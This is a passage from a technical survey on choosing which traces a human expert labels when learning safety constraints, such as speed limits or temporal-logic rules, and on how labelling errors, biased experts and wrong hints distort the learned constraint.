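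The learner can use a hint to rank candidate formulas, comparing those that match it first, or to prune them, searching only the matching ones unless none fits the labels. Correct hints about the kind of problem barely changed the number of labels when the learner used them for ranking. Pruning with them cut the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 (10%) for free traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 (16%) in the simulated worlds. It also reduced the number of formulas the program had to generate by about a fifth.

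These averages include targets for which the simulated expert had no useful hint. Ten of the 20 free targets matched none of the five kinds of problem, so a hint that does apply probably saves more labels than the average. Where the expert could state the requirement itself, doing so saved about two labels, and also naming the kind of problem saved almost no more. In the pickup-and-delivery run, the hint saved four labels out of 20.

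Two labels at 20 seconds each take 40 seconds, and an expert could easily take that long to put a requirement into words. So for formulas of this size, hints are worth having if the expert offers them anyway, but probably not worth a separate interview. They would be more useful where each trace takes minutes to watch. Pruning is the riskier way to use hints, because a wrong one can exclude the true rule (see the next section).

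### Uncertainty sampling

A version space does not rank the surviving rules, even if some are much more plausible than others. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, instead give each formula a probability. They are a different team from the Shah and colleagues who combined labels with comparisons. A task is non-Markov if it depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current state, as when a plate has to go on the table before a bowl.

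The probability that a trace is acceptable is then the total probability of the formulas that accept it. Uncertainty sampling picks the trace whose total is closest to 50%, because the learner is least able to guess the expert's label for that trace.

In one example, a robot lays a table with a fork, a bowl and a plate, and considers two formulas. The strict one, with a probability of 0.3, requires the bowl, forbids the fork and requires the plate to be placed before the bowl. The lenient one, with a probability of 0.7, has only the first two conditions. A run that places the fork has a 0% chance of being acceptable, and a run that places the plate and then the bowl has a 100% chance, so the robot would learn nothing from showing either to the teacher. A run that places only the bowl has a 70% chance, so the robot performs that one. If the teacher accepts it, the strict formula becomes very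 unlikely, and if the teacher rejects it, the lenient one does.

The example also shows why demonstrations alone can mislead the learner. When two formulas both fit a good run, Shah and colleagues' method favours the stricter one, because a run is less likely to satisfy a strict formula by accident. Each such demonstration doubles the stricter formula's odds for every extra condition it has. Suppose the teacher always shows the plate followed by the bowl. The odds on the strict formula start at 3 to 7, then rise to 6 to 7 after one demonstration and 96 to 7 after five. Its probability rises from 30% to 93%, although the teacher may have put the plate down first only out of habit. If the teacher then watched the robot place only the bowl and accepted the run, that one label would correct the mistake.

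Simulations produced the same pattern. A program generated a task with up to five places to visit and five to avoid, and gave the learner two correct demonstrations. The learner then received one to six more traces, which were either traces it had chosen by uncertainty, traces from random actions, or more correct demonstrations. In 200 runs for each number of traces, uncertainty sampling produced the beliefs closest to the true formula, and its advantage grew with the number of traces. Learning from demonstrations alone made the learner about as confident as uncertainty sampling did, but often in the wrong formula.

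Shah and colleagues then tested the method with 27 people, 15 in person and 12 by video link. Each person taught a robot arm to lay a table by giving two demonstrations and judging three runs the robot had chosen. The robot afterwards laid the table three times for each person and made no mistakes. This is one of the few experiments in which real people labelled whole traces chosen by an algorithm.

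The learned formulas were less accurate than the robot's behaviour. The most probable formula was exactly right for 16 of the 27 participants and wrong by one condition for another six. The robot could still lay the table correctly because it tried to satisfy many plausible formulas, so an unnecessary condition only limited the ways it could do so. In a runtime monitor, the same condition would cause false alarms. The researchers also told participants which arrangement to teach, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when people only vaguely know what they want. No group of participants judged randomly chosen runs, so only the simulations compare uncertainty sampling with random choice.

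To show the teacher an uncertain run, the robot has to carry it out. The program computes a policy that ends in the chosen outcome, and the robot follows it on a real table. A misplaced bowl does no harm, but a vehicle using the same method would carry out runs chosen because they have about an even chance of being unsafe. Outside a simulator, it is safer to search an archive of recorded runs for the one whose chance of being unsafe is closest to 50%, although the archive may contain no run near that level.

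### Novelty sampling

With a neural cost function, there is no list of candidates to compare, and the network's probabilities can be unreliable because networks often make confident predictions about situations absent from their training data. Instead of relying on these probabilities, Chirra and colleagues have the expert label a rollout only if it contains enough unfamiliar states, where they assume the network is most likely to be wrong.

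To recognise a familiar state, the program converts each state into a short code of plus and minus signs:

code(s) = sign(A × s)

Here s is the list of numbers that describes the state, and A is a table of random numbers fixed at the start. Each sign shows which side of a random dividing plane the state is on, so similar states usually share a code. The program counts how often each code has appeared in labelled traces and treats a state as novel if its code has a count of zero. A rollout with at least e novel states goes to the expert. Longer codes separate states more finely, so more rollouts go to the expert.

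This code depends on the proportions between a state's numbers, not their overall size. If speed were the only number in the state, 2 m/s and 8 m/s would have the same code, so a dangerously fast run would look familiar. States with many numbers are less prone to this, but an engineer should check that clearly different runs receive different codes before relying on the counts.

The number of questions falls during training because the policy visits fewer new states. The engineer sets e rather than the number of labels, so it is hard to predict how much expert time a project will take.

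Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with random choice and with entropy sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling that picks the traces whose states the network rates closest to 50%. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 labels on average, and the other methods had 2,000 each. Novelty sampling led to the best policies, and entropy sampling did better than random choice. Entropy sampling and random choice both did better when the number of labels per round decreased over time. The researchers ran a further check on a second task, with budgets of about 3,600 and 4,000 labels. Each comparison used only three training runs. They also confirmed that the network's predictions were less accurate on novel rollouts than on familiar ones.

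### From a verdict on the trace to labels on its states

Choosing a good rollout doesn't settle which of its states were unsafe. If p₁ to pₙ are the network's estimates that each state in a trace is safe, the probability that the whole trace is safe is their product:

P(trace is safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the states' probabilities of being safe follows from the rule that one unsafe state makes a trace unsafe, but the product is hard to use in training. If a trace has 500 states, each with a 0.99 probability of being safe, the product is below 1%. Chirra and colleagues found that training directly on this formula made the network's updates either explode or shrink to nothing.

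Chirra and colleagues solve this by changing how the method scores unsafe traces. The correct probability of an "unsafe" label is 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ. They replace it with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the probability that every state in the trace is unsafe. This amounts to giving every state its trace's label, as their training loop does, and makes training an ordinary classification problem. The substitute is never larger than the correct probability, so raising it also raises a lower bound on the correct one.

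However, the substitute formula wrongly treats harmless states in unsafe traces as unsafe. Suppose a trace has two states, which the network correctly gives safety ratings of 0.9 and 0.1. The correct formula gives an "unsafe" label a probability of 0.91, but the substitute gives it only 0.09, so training lowers the first state's rating. Only safe traces that contain the same state can raise it again.

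With correct labels, this can cause only false alarms. A truly unsafe state never appears in a trace labelled safe, so its rating should fall to zero. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost of a policy is therefore never below its true cost, so a policy within the learned limit is also within the true one. The proof assumes that every state has appeared in the labelled data. Novelty sampling helps cover more states, but a neural network still has to estimate ratings for states it hasn't seen, so the guarantee doesn't fully hold in practice.

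The table shows Chirra and colleagues' results for the seven tasks in which a simulated expert gave one verdict per trace. The reward is a percentage of the reward from the best run of a standard method that was given the true cost. The hours are based on an assumed 20 seconds of a person's time per trace.

| Task | Labels | Hours | Steps that broke the true rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 71% |
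| Point Circle | 890 | 4.9 | 1.9% | 80% |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 5.9 | 0.54% | 65% |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 10.7 | 0.29% | 83% |
| Biased Pendulum | 3,939 | 21.9 | 0% | 101% |
| Half-cheetah | 4,113 | 22.8 | 0.06% | 76% |
| Walker | 4,170 | 23.2 | 0.05% | 94% |

Two competing methods had labels for every rollout, on the order of 10,000 per task, and still did worse overall. In the half-cheetah task, one broke the speed limit on 59% of steps, and the other stayed within it but earned an eighth of the reward.

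False alarms probably explain some of the missing reward. In Car Circle, where the learned cost was especially inflated, Chirra and colleagues let the policy's learned cost go somewhat above the official limit, and its performance improved. This works only if the extra allowance is no larger than the inflation, which nobody can measure without the true cost. Keeping all the old labels is a simpler precaution. When the program kept only those from roughly the last two rounds, the policy became much too cautious.

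The label counts look similar in the harder tasks, but the expert has to do far more work. In Point Goal, where a robot drives between obstacles that it touches only briefly, the simulated expert judged each of the 1,000 steps in 7,892 traces separately, making almost 7.9 million judgements. At the 1.66 seconds per step that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured, a person would need about 3,600 hours. Marking only the beginning and end of each collision would take much less time, but the number of traces is still a poor guide to the workload when the expert judges single steps.

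### Requesting demonstrations at chosen points

If unsafe runs are unacceptable even for learning, the algorithm can choose where the expert demonstrates safe behaviour instead of choosing traces for the expert to label. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses this approach to find the shape of obstacles the learner can't see. The algorithm picks a starting point and a destination, and the expert shows a safe route between them.

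The method assumes that the expert takes a short, smooth path and that the learner knows this. Such a path is nearly straight unless something is in the way, so if it curves for no other reason, it must be touching the edge of something forbidden. The learner can infer which side the obstacle is on from the direction of the curve. For each moment of the demonstration, the learner checks whether the known goals and limits alone can explain the movement. Where they can't, it records a point on the edge of the unknown constraint.

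The program fits a Gaussian process to these points. This is a statistical model that predicts the edge everywhere and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then draws several possible obstacle shapes from the model. For each shape, it finds the point on the edge where the prediction is most uncertain and picks a start and a destination so that the shortest safe route between them should touch that point. Because the edge might curve outwards or inwards there, the program makes one request for each case. A random start and destination often give a route through open space, which shows only that the open space is safe.

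Qiu and colleagues compared these requests with randomly chosen ones. After the final round, they tested whether the learned constraint classified thousands of random positions correctly.

| Simulated system | Errors with chosen requests | Errors with random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, three obstacle shapes | 0.04%, 0% and 0.44% | 2.12%, 0.88% and 5.08% |
| Quadcopter | 0.81% | 5.77% |
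| Point moving in three dimensions | 0.86% | 2.76% |
| Point moving in two dimensions, rectangular obstacle | 2.38% | 3.08% |

The gain was large for complicated shapes, with errors falling to about a seventh for the quadcopter, but small for the rectangle. Most of the remaining errors were near the obstacles' edges. The researchers also tested the method on a real seven-jointed robot arm. They report that it recovered the obstacle better than random requests did, but they give no error rates.

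It is hard to tell from the comparison how much expert time the method saves, because Qiu and colleagues report the accuracy after each round but not the total number of demonstrations, or how many random requests would have reached the same accuracy. The simulations also used demonstrations generated by an optimisation program rather than a person. A person who keeps half a metre away from an obstacle out of caution would violate the assumption that the path touches its edge, and the learner would place the edge half a metre too far out.

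The expert never has to enter the forbidden area, but the requested points may lie inside it. The program accepts a starting point if its model gives at least a 55% chance that the point is safe, or 30% for some requests. These thresholds help it place routes close to the edge of the forbidden area. On a real machine, the expert needs a way to refuse a request. A refusal would be a useful label, but the method doesn't use it as one.

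### Matching the rule to the project

None of these experiments compared the selection rules on the same task, so their label counts don't show which rule is best. The practical requirements are usually enough to narrow the choice.

| Rule | What the learner needs | Does anyone have to carry out an unsafe run? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing queries | A complete list of candidates that includes the true rule | Not if the expert can judge a written sequence, an animation or a simulation | Roy and Huang, simulated expert |
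| Uncertainty sampling | Probabilities for the candidates or a reliable estimate of uncertainty | Yes, unless the run comes from a simulator or an archive | Shah and colleagues (2020), simulated expert and 27 people |
| Novelty sampling | Rollouts and a way to recognise similar states | The policy's own rollouts may be unsafe, but the rule requests no extra ones | Chirra and colleagues, simulated expert |
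| Requested demonstrations | The expert's goal and near-optimal routes | No, if the expert can refuse a dangerous start or destination | Qiu and colleagues, computed demonstrations |

The form of the constraint often determines how to choose the traces. Distinguishing queries suit short rules about the order of events because the expert can judge a trace such as "pickup, pickup, delivery" by reading it, without anyone moving a robot. Comfort and smooth movement are harder to judge from a description, so the expert needs at least a visually realistic simulation.

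Novelty sampling has the fewest requirements, but it doesn't account for how informative a label would be. In the speed-limit example, once the expert has labelled a run at 4 m/s unsafe, a first run at 8 m/s is novel but uninformative. A run at 3.1 m/s might look familiar even though the learner can't classify it. If a template is available, it therefore seems better to choose traces by comparing the limits that still fit the labels. Novelty sampling makes more sense for neural cost functions, where such a simple comparison isn't possible.

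Combining rules could also help. An engineer might use novelty sampling until the expert finds the first violations, then switch to traces on which the candidates disagree. A distinguishing query can find the edge of a known danger quickly, but novelty sampling gives some protection against dangers that no candidate describes.

### Choosing several traces at once

Selecting one trace at a time uses the fewest labels because each choice can take all earlier labels into account. This is practical when the next trace takes seconds to select, as in Roy and Huang's experiments. If each round requires hours of policy training or a booking at a test track, the expert has to label a batch of traces per round.

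The most uncertain traces make a poor batch. Suppose the speed limit must lie between 2.5 and 4.0 m/s, with every value equally likely. The five most uncertain runs in an archive might peak at 3.23, 3.24, 3.25, 3.26 and 3.27 m/s. If the expert calls all five safe, the limit must lie between 3.27 and 4.0 m/s, a range hardly narrower than a single label at 3.25 m/s would have left. Five runs spread evenly from 2.75 to 3.75 m/s would have left a range only 0.25 m/s wide.

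If the expert labels b evenly spaced traces per round, each round divides the width of the range by b + 1. The table shows what it takes to narrow a range of 10 m/s to 0.1 m/s or less. The last column assumes 20 seconds per label and an hour to prepare each round.

| Traces per round | Rounds | Total labels | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 hours 2 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 hours 4 minutes |
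| 9 | 2 | 18 | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 hour 33 minutes |

Labelling nine traces per round instead of one requires 11 more labels, which take the expert less than four minutes, and saves five hours. Increasing the batch from nine to 99 saves another half an hour but requires 81 more labels. If preparing a round took only a minute, single traces would be about as fast as batches of three and would require fewer labels.

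The same principle applies when the candidates have no natural order. Suppose eight rules remain and the learner must choose a batch of three traces. If all three divide the rules into the same two groups of four, the second and third labels add nothing and four rules survive. If instead the second trace splits each group of four into pairs and the third splits each pair, the three labels leave a single rule. A program can build such a batch before the expert labels any of it, by adding one trace at a time and choosing whichever best divides all the groups that the earlier traces would create.

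Chirra and colleagues' algorithm removes some of the redundancy automatically. It updates its counts after each rollout it shows to the expert, so a near-copy later in the same round no longer counts as novel. Very long codes can make this less effective, because even near-identical rollouts can then look new.

Qiu and colleagues vary their requests by drawing different obstacle shapes from the model and making two requests for each shape. But if several of these shapes agree about part of the edge, their most uncertain points may nearly coincide. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on where the observations are, not on their values, so the program could treat each planned request as already answered, recalculate the uncertainty, and choose the next request somewhere else.

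A project that already labels rollouts in rounds can often label fewer per round without changing anything else. For a single speed limit, binary search over a round's 50 rollouts, sorted by peak speed, takes six labels. Over the six rounds that the half-cheetah needed on average, this would replace 300 labels with 36 and give the same constraint, if the expert makes no mistakes. The search also gives the share of rollouts that are safe, which is needed to decide when to stop the loop.

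## How labelling errors shape the learned constraint

An algorithm that chooses its traces well needs few labels, so each wrong label does more harm. In the speed-limit example, where the true limit is 3.2 m/s, seven correct labels locate the limit to within 0.08 m/s, but a wrong label on the first run can shift the estimate by 1.8 m/s. Whether more labels can correct the estimate depends on why the label was wrong.

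### Why experts give wrong labels

Some errors are random. A tired expert presses the wrong key or looks away at the wrong moment, and would probably give the right label if the same run came up again.

Other errors come from runs that are hard to judge. Nobody can reliably tell a run at 3.1 m/s from one at 3.3 m/s by eye, so labels close to the limit are partly guesses. Active learning makes these errors more common because it mostly selects runs near the limit for labelling.

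A systematic error recurs whenever the expert sees a similar run. For example, an expert who believes the limit is 3.7 m/s will call every run at 3.5 m/s safe. Unclear instructions can cause systematic errors across a whole team. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tests AI agents that operate phones, and its labels depend on a written rule about what an agent may do without asking the user. When the researchers changed the rule and relabelled the same recorded actions, the share of one agent's actions labelled unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34%. Two careful experts with different rules in mind could disagree just as much.

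Experts also make mistakes because they can't see everything that matters. Suppose a delivery robot can safely drive at 3.2 m/s when empty but only at 2.4 m/s with a heavy load. The trace records the load, but the expert watches a video that doesn't show it. The expert will call a loaded run at 3.0 m/s safe, and so will any colleague who watches the same video. These labels give the learner no evidence that the load matters.

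Conversely, if the expert can see the load but the trace doesn't record it, two runs with identical traces can have different labels. Both labels are correct, but the learner can't distinguish the difference from random error. Collecting more labels won't help in either case. The engineer has to show the expert the missing information or add it to the trace.

### How often people disagree

Researchers rarely know the true label for a real system, so they usually report how often annotators disagree. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, two annotators using written safety criteria for each case disagreed on 6 of 216 runs (2.8%). In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had stayed within its stated authority and safety limits throughout a run, and they disagreed on 32 of 160 runs (20%).

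If two people make random errors at the same rate η, they disagree on a safe-or-unsafe label with probability 2η(1 − η). A disagreement rate of 2.8% corresponds to an error rate of about 1.4%, and a rate of 20% to about 11%. These estimates leave out mistakes that both people make, so the real error rates could be higher.

How much annotators agree also depends on what they are judging. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators scored agents' runs from 0 to 3 for the risk of the agent's actions and for its helpfulness. Their risk scores matched exactly 91.5% of the time, but their helpfulness scores matched only 49.6% of the time. This is another reason to ask annotators about safety separately from other aims.

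People can also differ consistently in how strict they are. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people reviewed the same 76 chatbot responses that an automated judge had labelled unsafe, and considered 7, 5 and 15 of them safe, respectively. A gap that large suggests different standards more than a few random slips.

Highly trained experts can disagree on safety labels. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies a safety step in gallbladder removal, where the surgeon must clearly expose certain structures before clipping any of them. Three experts from a pool of twenty judged each video. The panel found the step insufficient in 495 training videos, but in 135 of these (27%), one of the three experts had passed it. A project with one expert per video would therefore have passed about 9% of the insufficient videos. The paper also cites video reviews showing that surgeons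 often believe they have completed the step when they haven't.

None of these figures comes from people judging a moving robot or vehicle, so the labelling error rate for a speed limit is still a guess. The calculations below mostly use 10%, which is close to the higher of the two estimates for computer agents.

### One wrong answer in a binary search

If the expert wrongly labels the first run of the binary search, at 5 m/s, as safe, the search discards every limit below 5 m/s. The expert correctly labels the next six runs, which peak at 7.5, 6.25, 5.63, 5.31, 5.16 and 5.08 m/s, as unsafe, and the search ends with a limit between 5.0 and 5.08 m/s. Even if the learner returns 5.0, the constraint misses every violation that peaks between the true limit of 3.2 m/s and 5.0 m/s. If peak speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, that is 26% of all violations.

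If the labeller makes the opposite mistake and marks the safe run at 2.5 m/s as unsafe, the learned limit falls somewhere between 2.42 and 2.5 m/s. A limit at the lower end of that range flags 24% of safe runs.

In both cases the search ends next to the run with the wrong label. The learned limit is therefore off by roughly that run's distance from the true limit, so mistakes on runs close to the true limit are fairly harmless. The table is for an expert who judges speed by eye, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. It covers the seven runs that binary search selects when every earlier label is correct.

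| Peak speed of the run (m/s) | Correct label | Chance of a wrong label | Effect of a wrong label on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Unsafe | 0.02% | 1.8 m/s too high |
| 2.5 | Safe | 8% | 0.7 m/s too low |
| 3.75 | Unsafe | 14% | 0.55 m/s too high |
| 3.125 | Safe | 44% | About 0.1 m/s too low |
| 3.44 | Unsafe | 32% | 0.24 m/s too high |
| 3.28 | Unsafe | 44% | 0.08 m/s too high |
| 3.203 | Unsafe | 50% | Less than 0.01 m/s too high |

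Mislabelling the run at 5 m/s would distort the learned limit the most, but this expert would hardly ever misjudge it. The runs at 2.5 and 3.75 m/s are more worrying, because mistakes on them are fairly likely and move the limit by more than 0.5 m/s. The last two labels are little better than random guesses. An engineer could leave them out and subtract a safety margin from the limit instead.

A consistent bias instead shifts the learned constraint. If the expert sees every speed as 0.5 m/s slower than it is, the search settles near 3.7 m/s. More labels would bring the estimate closer to 3.7 m/s without correcting the bias.

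### Why a strict version space never recovers

A learner that keeps only the candidates that fit every label deletes the true limit as soon as the expert mislabels a trace. Later labels can't restore it, because they can only remove candidates.

When the questions are well chosen, labelling errors never empty the version space, so no contradiction arises that could reveal them. Every run in a binary search peaks inside the remaining range, so some limits survive whichever answer the expert gives. Each of Roy and Huang's distinguishing queries separates two formulas that fit all the earlier labels, so one of the two always survives. Even if the expert answered at random, the learner would still finish with a formula that fits every answer.

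Labelling randomly chosen traces is less efficient than active learning, but it provides some protection against labelling errors. If an archive contains 40 runs between 3.2 and 5 m/s and the expert labels most of them unsafe, a "safe" label at 5 m/s clearly contradicts the others. Active learning needs fewer labels partly because it skips the runs that would have exposed the mistake.

For a single threshold, the engineer can check the final range by asking the expert to relabel the runs at its two ends without seeing the earlier labels. If the true limit lies outside the range, either the "safe" label at the bottom or the "unsafe" label at the top must be wrong. In the first example, the expert would probably now call the run at 5 m/s unsafe, and the search could resume between 0 and 5 m/s. The check needs only two more labels, but it can miss an error if the expert makes the same mistake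 twice.

### Repeating every label

If the expert makes random errors in 10% of answers, the probability of at least one mistake in seven answers is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If the expert labels each run three times and the majority decides, only 2.8% of answers are wrong. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the search falls to 18%, but the search takes 21 labels. Five labels per run reduce the chance to 6% but require 35 labels.

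The expert can skip any label that can't change the majority, such as a third label when the first two agree. This reduces the averages from 21 labels to about 15 and from 35 to about 23, with the same chance of a mistake. The repeats should be some time apart and mixed with other runs, since an expert who remembers the first answer is likely to give it again.

Asking the same expert to label a trace repeatedly doesn't correct systematic errors. An expert who wrongly believes the speed limit is 3.7 m/s will label a run at 3.5 m/s safe every time, and the unanimous answers may give the engineer false confidence.

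Asking several experts helps only if most of them would get the answer right. Suppose 40% of qualified surgeons would pass a certain insufficient video. A panel of three chosen at random would pass it by majority vote 35% of the time, and even a panel of nine would pass it 27% of the time. For a trace like this, the label depends heavily on who is on the panel.

### Learners that tolerate wrong labels

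Instead of deleting a rule after one disagreement, a learner can return the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed this approach in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). They showed that it works for any finite class of rules if the expert's errors are random and the error rate η is below one half. In their bound, random errors multiply the number of labels by

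1/(1 − 2η)²

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² comes from the traces on which the true rule and some wrong rule disagree. On average, a share 1 − η of the labels on these traces agrees with the true rule and a share η agrees with the wrong one, so the true rule leads by 1 − 2η. Halving this lead quadruples the number of labels needed to distinguish it from chance, which is why the term is squared. The factor is 1.6 at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

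A wrong rule can win only if at least half of the labels on those traces are wrong. Calculating how unlikely that is gives a version of the earlier finite-class formula that allows for random errors:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))

The other symbols mean the same as before. For one blank with 20 possible values and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 300 labels at an error rate of 10% and 600 at 20%, compared with 120 if the expert makes no mistakes. A project can therefore still learn a good constraint from a fairly careless expert if the mistakes are random.

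Active learners can also tolerate errors by giving each candidate a probability instead of deleting it. This method is called noisy binary search when it is applied to a threshold. Suppose every limit from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely at first, the error rate is 10%, and the expert wrongly calls the run at 5 m/s safe. The limits below 5 m/s then together keep 10% of the probability instead of dropping to zero.

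The learner next requests the run that divides the probability in half, which peaks at 7.22 m/s. After a correct "unsafe" label there, the limits below 5 m/s have 18% of the probability. Correct labels at the next two runs, 5.99 and 5.30 m/s, raise this to 32% and then 58%. The following run peaks at 4.29 m/s, so the search has returned to the correct half of the range.

By a standard result in information theory, a label with a 10% chance of being wrong provides about 53% as much information as one that is certain to be correct. The learner therefore needs about 13 such labels to narrow the range as far as seven correct ones would, plus a few more for confidence in the result. This usually takes fewer labels than repeating every one. However, the calculation assumes the same error rate for every run, and people make more errors on runs close to the limit, so the learner would be overconfident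 about the last few steps.

Similar methods exist for temporal logic. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021), Gaglione, Neider and colleagues look for the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than a chosen share of the traces. This share must be chosen carefully when violations are rare. If 2% of traces are unsafe and the engineer tolerates 5% misclassified traces, a formula that classifies every trace as safe meets the tolerance and is about as small as a formula can be. For STL, Bombara and Belta build decision trees from the conditions that best separate safe traces from unsafe ones, without requiring a perfect fit. Yifru and Baheri's learner also tolerates some wrong labels, because it minimizes balanced error without requiring it to reach zero.

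Chirra and colleagues' method tolerates some labelling errors because it counts how often each state appears in safe and unsafe traces. If an unsafe state appears in ten traces and the expert mislabels one of them as safe, the count is still nine to one, so the learner marks the state as unsafe. But if a state appears in only one trace, a single wrong label can make the learner misclassify it. The proof that the learned cost never falls below the true cost also fails if the expert can label an unsafe trace as safe.

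Few experiments have tested how well these newer methods handle human mistakes. Yifru and Baheri, Roy and Huang, Li and colleagues, and Chirra and colleagues all used simulated experts that never mislabelled a trace. All but Yifru and Baheri explicitly leave noisy human labels to future work.

### Rare violations and the balanced error

When violations are rare, even a careful expert can produce more wrong "unsafe" labels than right ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 traces are unsafe and the expert mislabels 3% of all traces at random. The expert will label about 29 safe traces and about 19 unsafe traces "unsafe", so roughly 60% of the "unsafe" labels will be wrong.

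The balanced error, which averages the false-alarm rate and the missed-violation rate, increases the influence of these mistakes. Suppose the data contain 300 traces labelled safe and 20 labelled unsafe. Misclassifying one trace from each group adds these amounts to the score:

- labelled safe: ½ × 1/300, or 0.17 percentage points
- labelled unsafe: ½ × 1/20, or 2.5 percentage points

A wrong "unsafe" label has fifteen times the weight of a wrong "safe" label. The learner will therefore produce false alarms on up to 14 traces correctly labelled "safe" to fit one wrong "unsafe" label.

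In the speed-limit example, suppose the expert mislabels a safe run at 3.1 m/s as unsafe. If the 300 safe runs are spread evenly between 0 and 3.2 m/s, about nine of them peak above 3.1 m/s. Lowering the limit to just below 3.1 m/s adds about 1.5 points in total for those nine runs and removes 2.5 points for the mislabelled one, so the learner lowers it. If the mislabelled run had peaked at 2.5 m/s, about 66 safe runs would have been faster, and the label would not have changed the limit.

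Rollouts are rarely spread that evenly. If a cautious policy produced most of the safe runs and their speeds peak around 2 m/s, there may be fewer than 15 safe runs above 2.5 m/s. A single labelling error could then lower the learned speed limit by 0.7 m/s.

Wrong "safe" labels usually have much less effect. If the expert labels a run at 4.5 m/s "safe", raising the limit to 4.5 m/s reduces the balanced error by only 0.17 points. If even one run between 3.2 and 4.5 m/s is labelled "unsafe", raising the limit past it adds 2.5 points. Using the balanced error therefore gives some protection against a limit that is too high, but it also causes more false alarms. The protection disappears if no run in that range is labelled "unsafe", because the learner can then raise the limit without adding any error.

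The weights also show which labels to check first. At 20 seconds each, the 20 "unsafe" labels take less than seven minutes to review, and the 300 "safe" ones take 100 minutes. Of the "safe" labels, the engineer could review only those on the fastest runs, since a mistake on a slow run hardly affects the limit.

### When the policy moves into a mislabelled region

A gap in the "unsafe" labels is most likely early in the loop of training and labelling. Suppose the expert wrongly labels one of the first 20 traces as safe, and that run peaks at 4.5 m/s. The other runs labelled safe all peak below 2.5 m/s, and the runs labelled unsafe all peak above 6 m/s. Any limit from 4.5 to 6 m/s fits these labels, so the learner might return 5.2 m/s. If the policy then drives just below that limit and its 50 rollouts peak between 4.8 and 5.1 m/s, all 50 are unsafe because of the one wrong label.

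The share of wrong labels in the data doesn't show how often the trained policy will be unsafe, because training can lead the policy to spend most of its time in a small mislabelled region. The mistake affects only one label in 20 in the earlier traces, but it could affect a much larger share of the trained policy's behaviour.

If the mistake was random, the next rounds will probably correct it. Even at a 10% error rate, the expert labels about 45 of the 50 rollouts unsafe, and the learner lowers the limit to just below their speeds. The wrong label at 4.5 m/s can keep the limit too high for another round. The policy then drives at around 4.5 m/s, and dozens of new "unsafe" labels outweigh the old "safe" one. Correcting the mistake takes two rounds and about 100 unsafe rollouts, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be disastrous on a road.

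A strict version space would instead become empty. Once the expert labels a run at 4.4 m/s unsafe, no limit fits both that label and the "safe" label at 4.5 m/s. Someone then has to find the wrong label by hand, but the engineer at least learns that there is a mistake.

If the mistake was systematic, the expert will repeat it on the new rollouts and may label at least 90% of them "safe", in which case the loop stops and returns a policy that is unsafe on nearly every run. A second expert with different habits might notice the mistake, or an independent measurement, such as a speedometer reading or an incident record, might reveal it.

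Correcting the learned constraint also requires more labels after the policy changes. In Li and colleagues' navigation task, the policy stayed within its cost limit only when the learner also had labels on the policy's own rollouts. The simulated expert made no labelling errors, but the result suggests that labelling new rollouts helps correct a constraint that is too permissive, whatever the cause.

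### Wrong hints

An expert who correctly calls a run unsafe can still be wrong about the reason. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety reviewed 50 unsafe runs of AI agents, using a full set of definitions. They matched the benchmark's final label between 60% and 72% of the time for the kind of failure, and between 80% and 88% of the time for the resulting harm. The categories differ from those in Roy and Huang's hints, but the result suggests that people identify the kind of failure less reliably than the harm.

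Roy and Huang tested wrong hints with a simulated expert whose labels were all correct. Without hints, the learner found the right rule in every run. When it used wrong hints about the kind of problem to prune its list of candidates, it found the right rule in 74 of 100 runs with free traces and 43 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds.

Wrong hints that stated a detailed requirement reduced successes to 58 of 100 runs with free traces. These hints were close to the truth because, for each target formula, Roy and Huang had chosen the wrong requirement that conflicted with the fewest acceptable short traces.

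Pruning fails for much the same reason as a strict version space. Once a formula that matches the hint fits the starting traces, at least one such formula remains after each later question, so the search never widens to the full list. But some failures were trivial. In one, the learned formula differed from the true one only on an empty trace.

A wrong hint can also make the learner look more efficient. With wrong hints about the kind of problem, pruning reduced the average number of labels to 13.7 for free traces and 8.8 in the simulated worlds, fewer than the learner needed with correct hints. An engineer therefore can't treat a low label count as a sign that the hint was right.

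When the learner used a wrong hint to rank the formulas, it started with those that matched the hint but still considered all the others, so every run succeeded and the average number of labels changed by at most 3%. Pruning with correct hints saves only about two labels, so ranking seems the better default. An engineer who wants to prune could remove the restriction at the end and let the learner compare its answer with the full list of formulas, which would take some computing time and a few more labels.

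### What prevention and correction cost

Reviewing doubtful labels can take very little time. In the Road Runner game, for example, Saunders and colleagues cut the death rate to a twentieth with 20 minutes of corrections. A program can find candidates for review by listing the labels that contradict the fitted constraint. But an expert who reviews only those labels may learn to agree with the constraint. It is safer to mix in some labels that fit and to hide which labels the program listed.

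Clear instructions take some time to write, but they help prevent systematic errors. The criteria written for each case in *LPS-Bench* may explain its low disagreement rate. Chirra and colleagues argue that people label more consistently when one unsafe state is enough to label a trace unsafe than when they have to count unsafe states or rely on a general impression.

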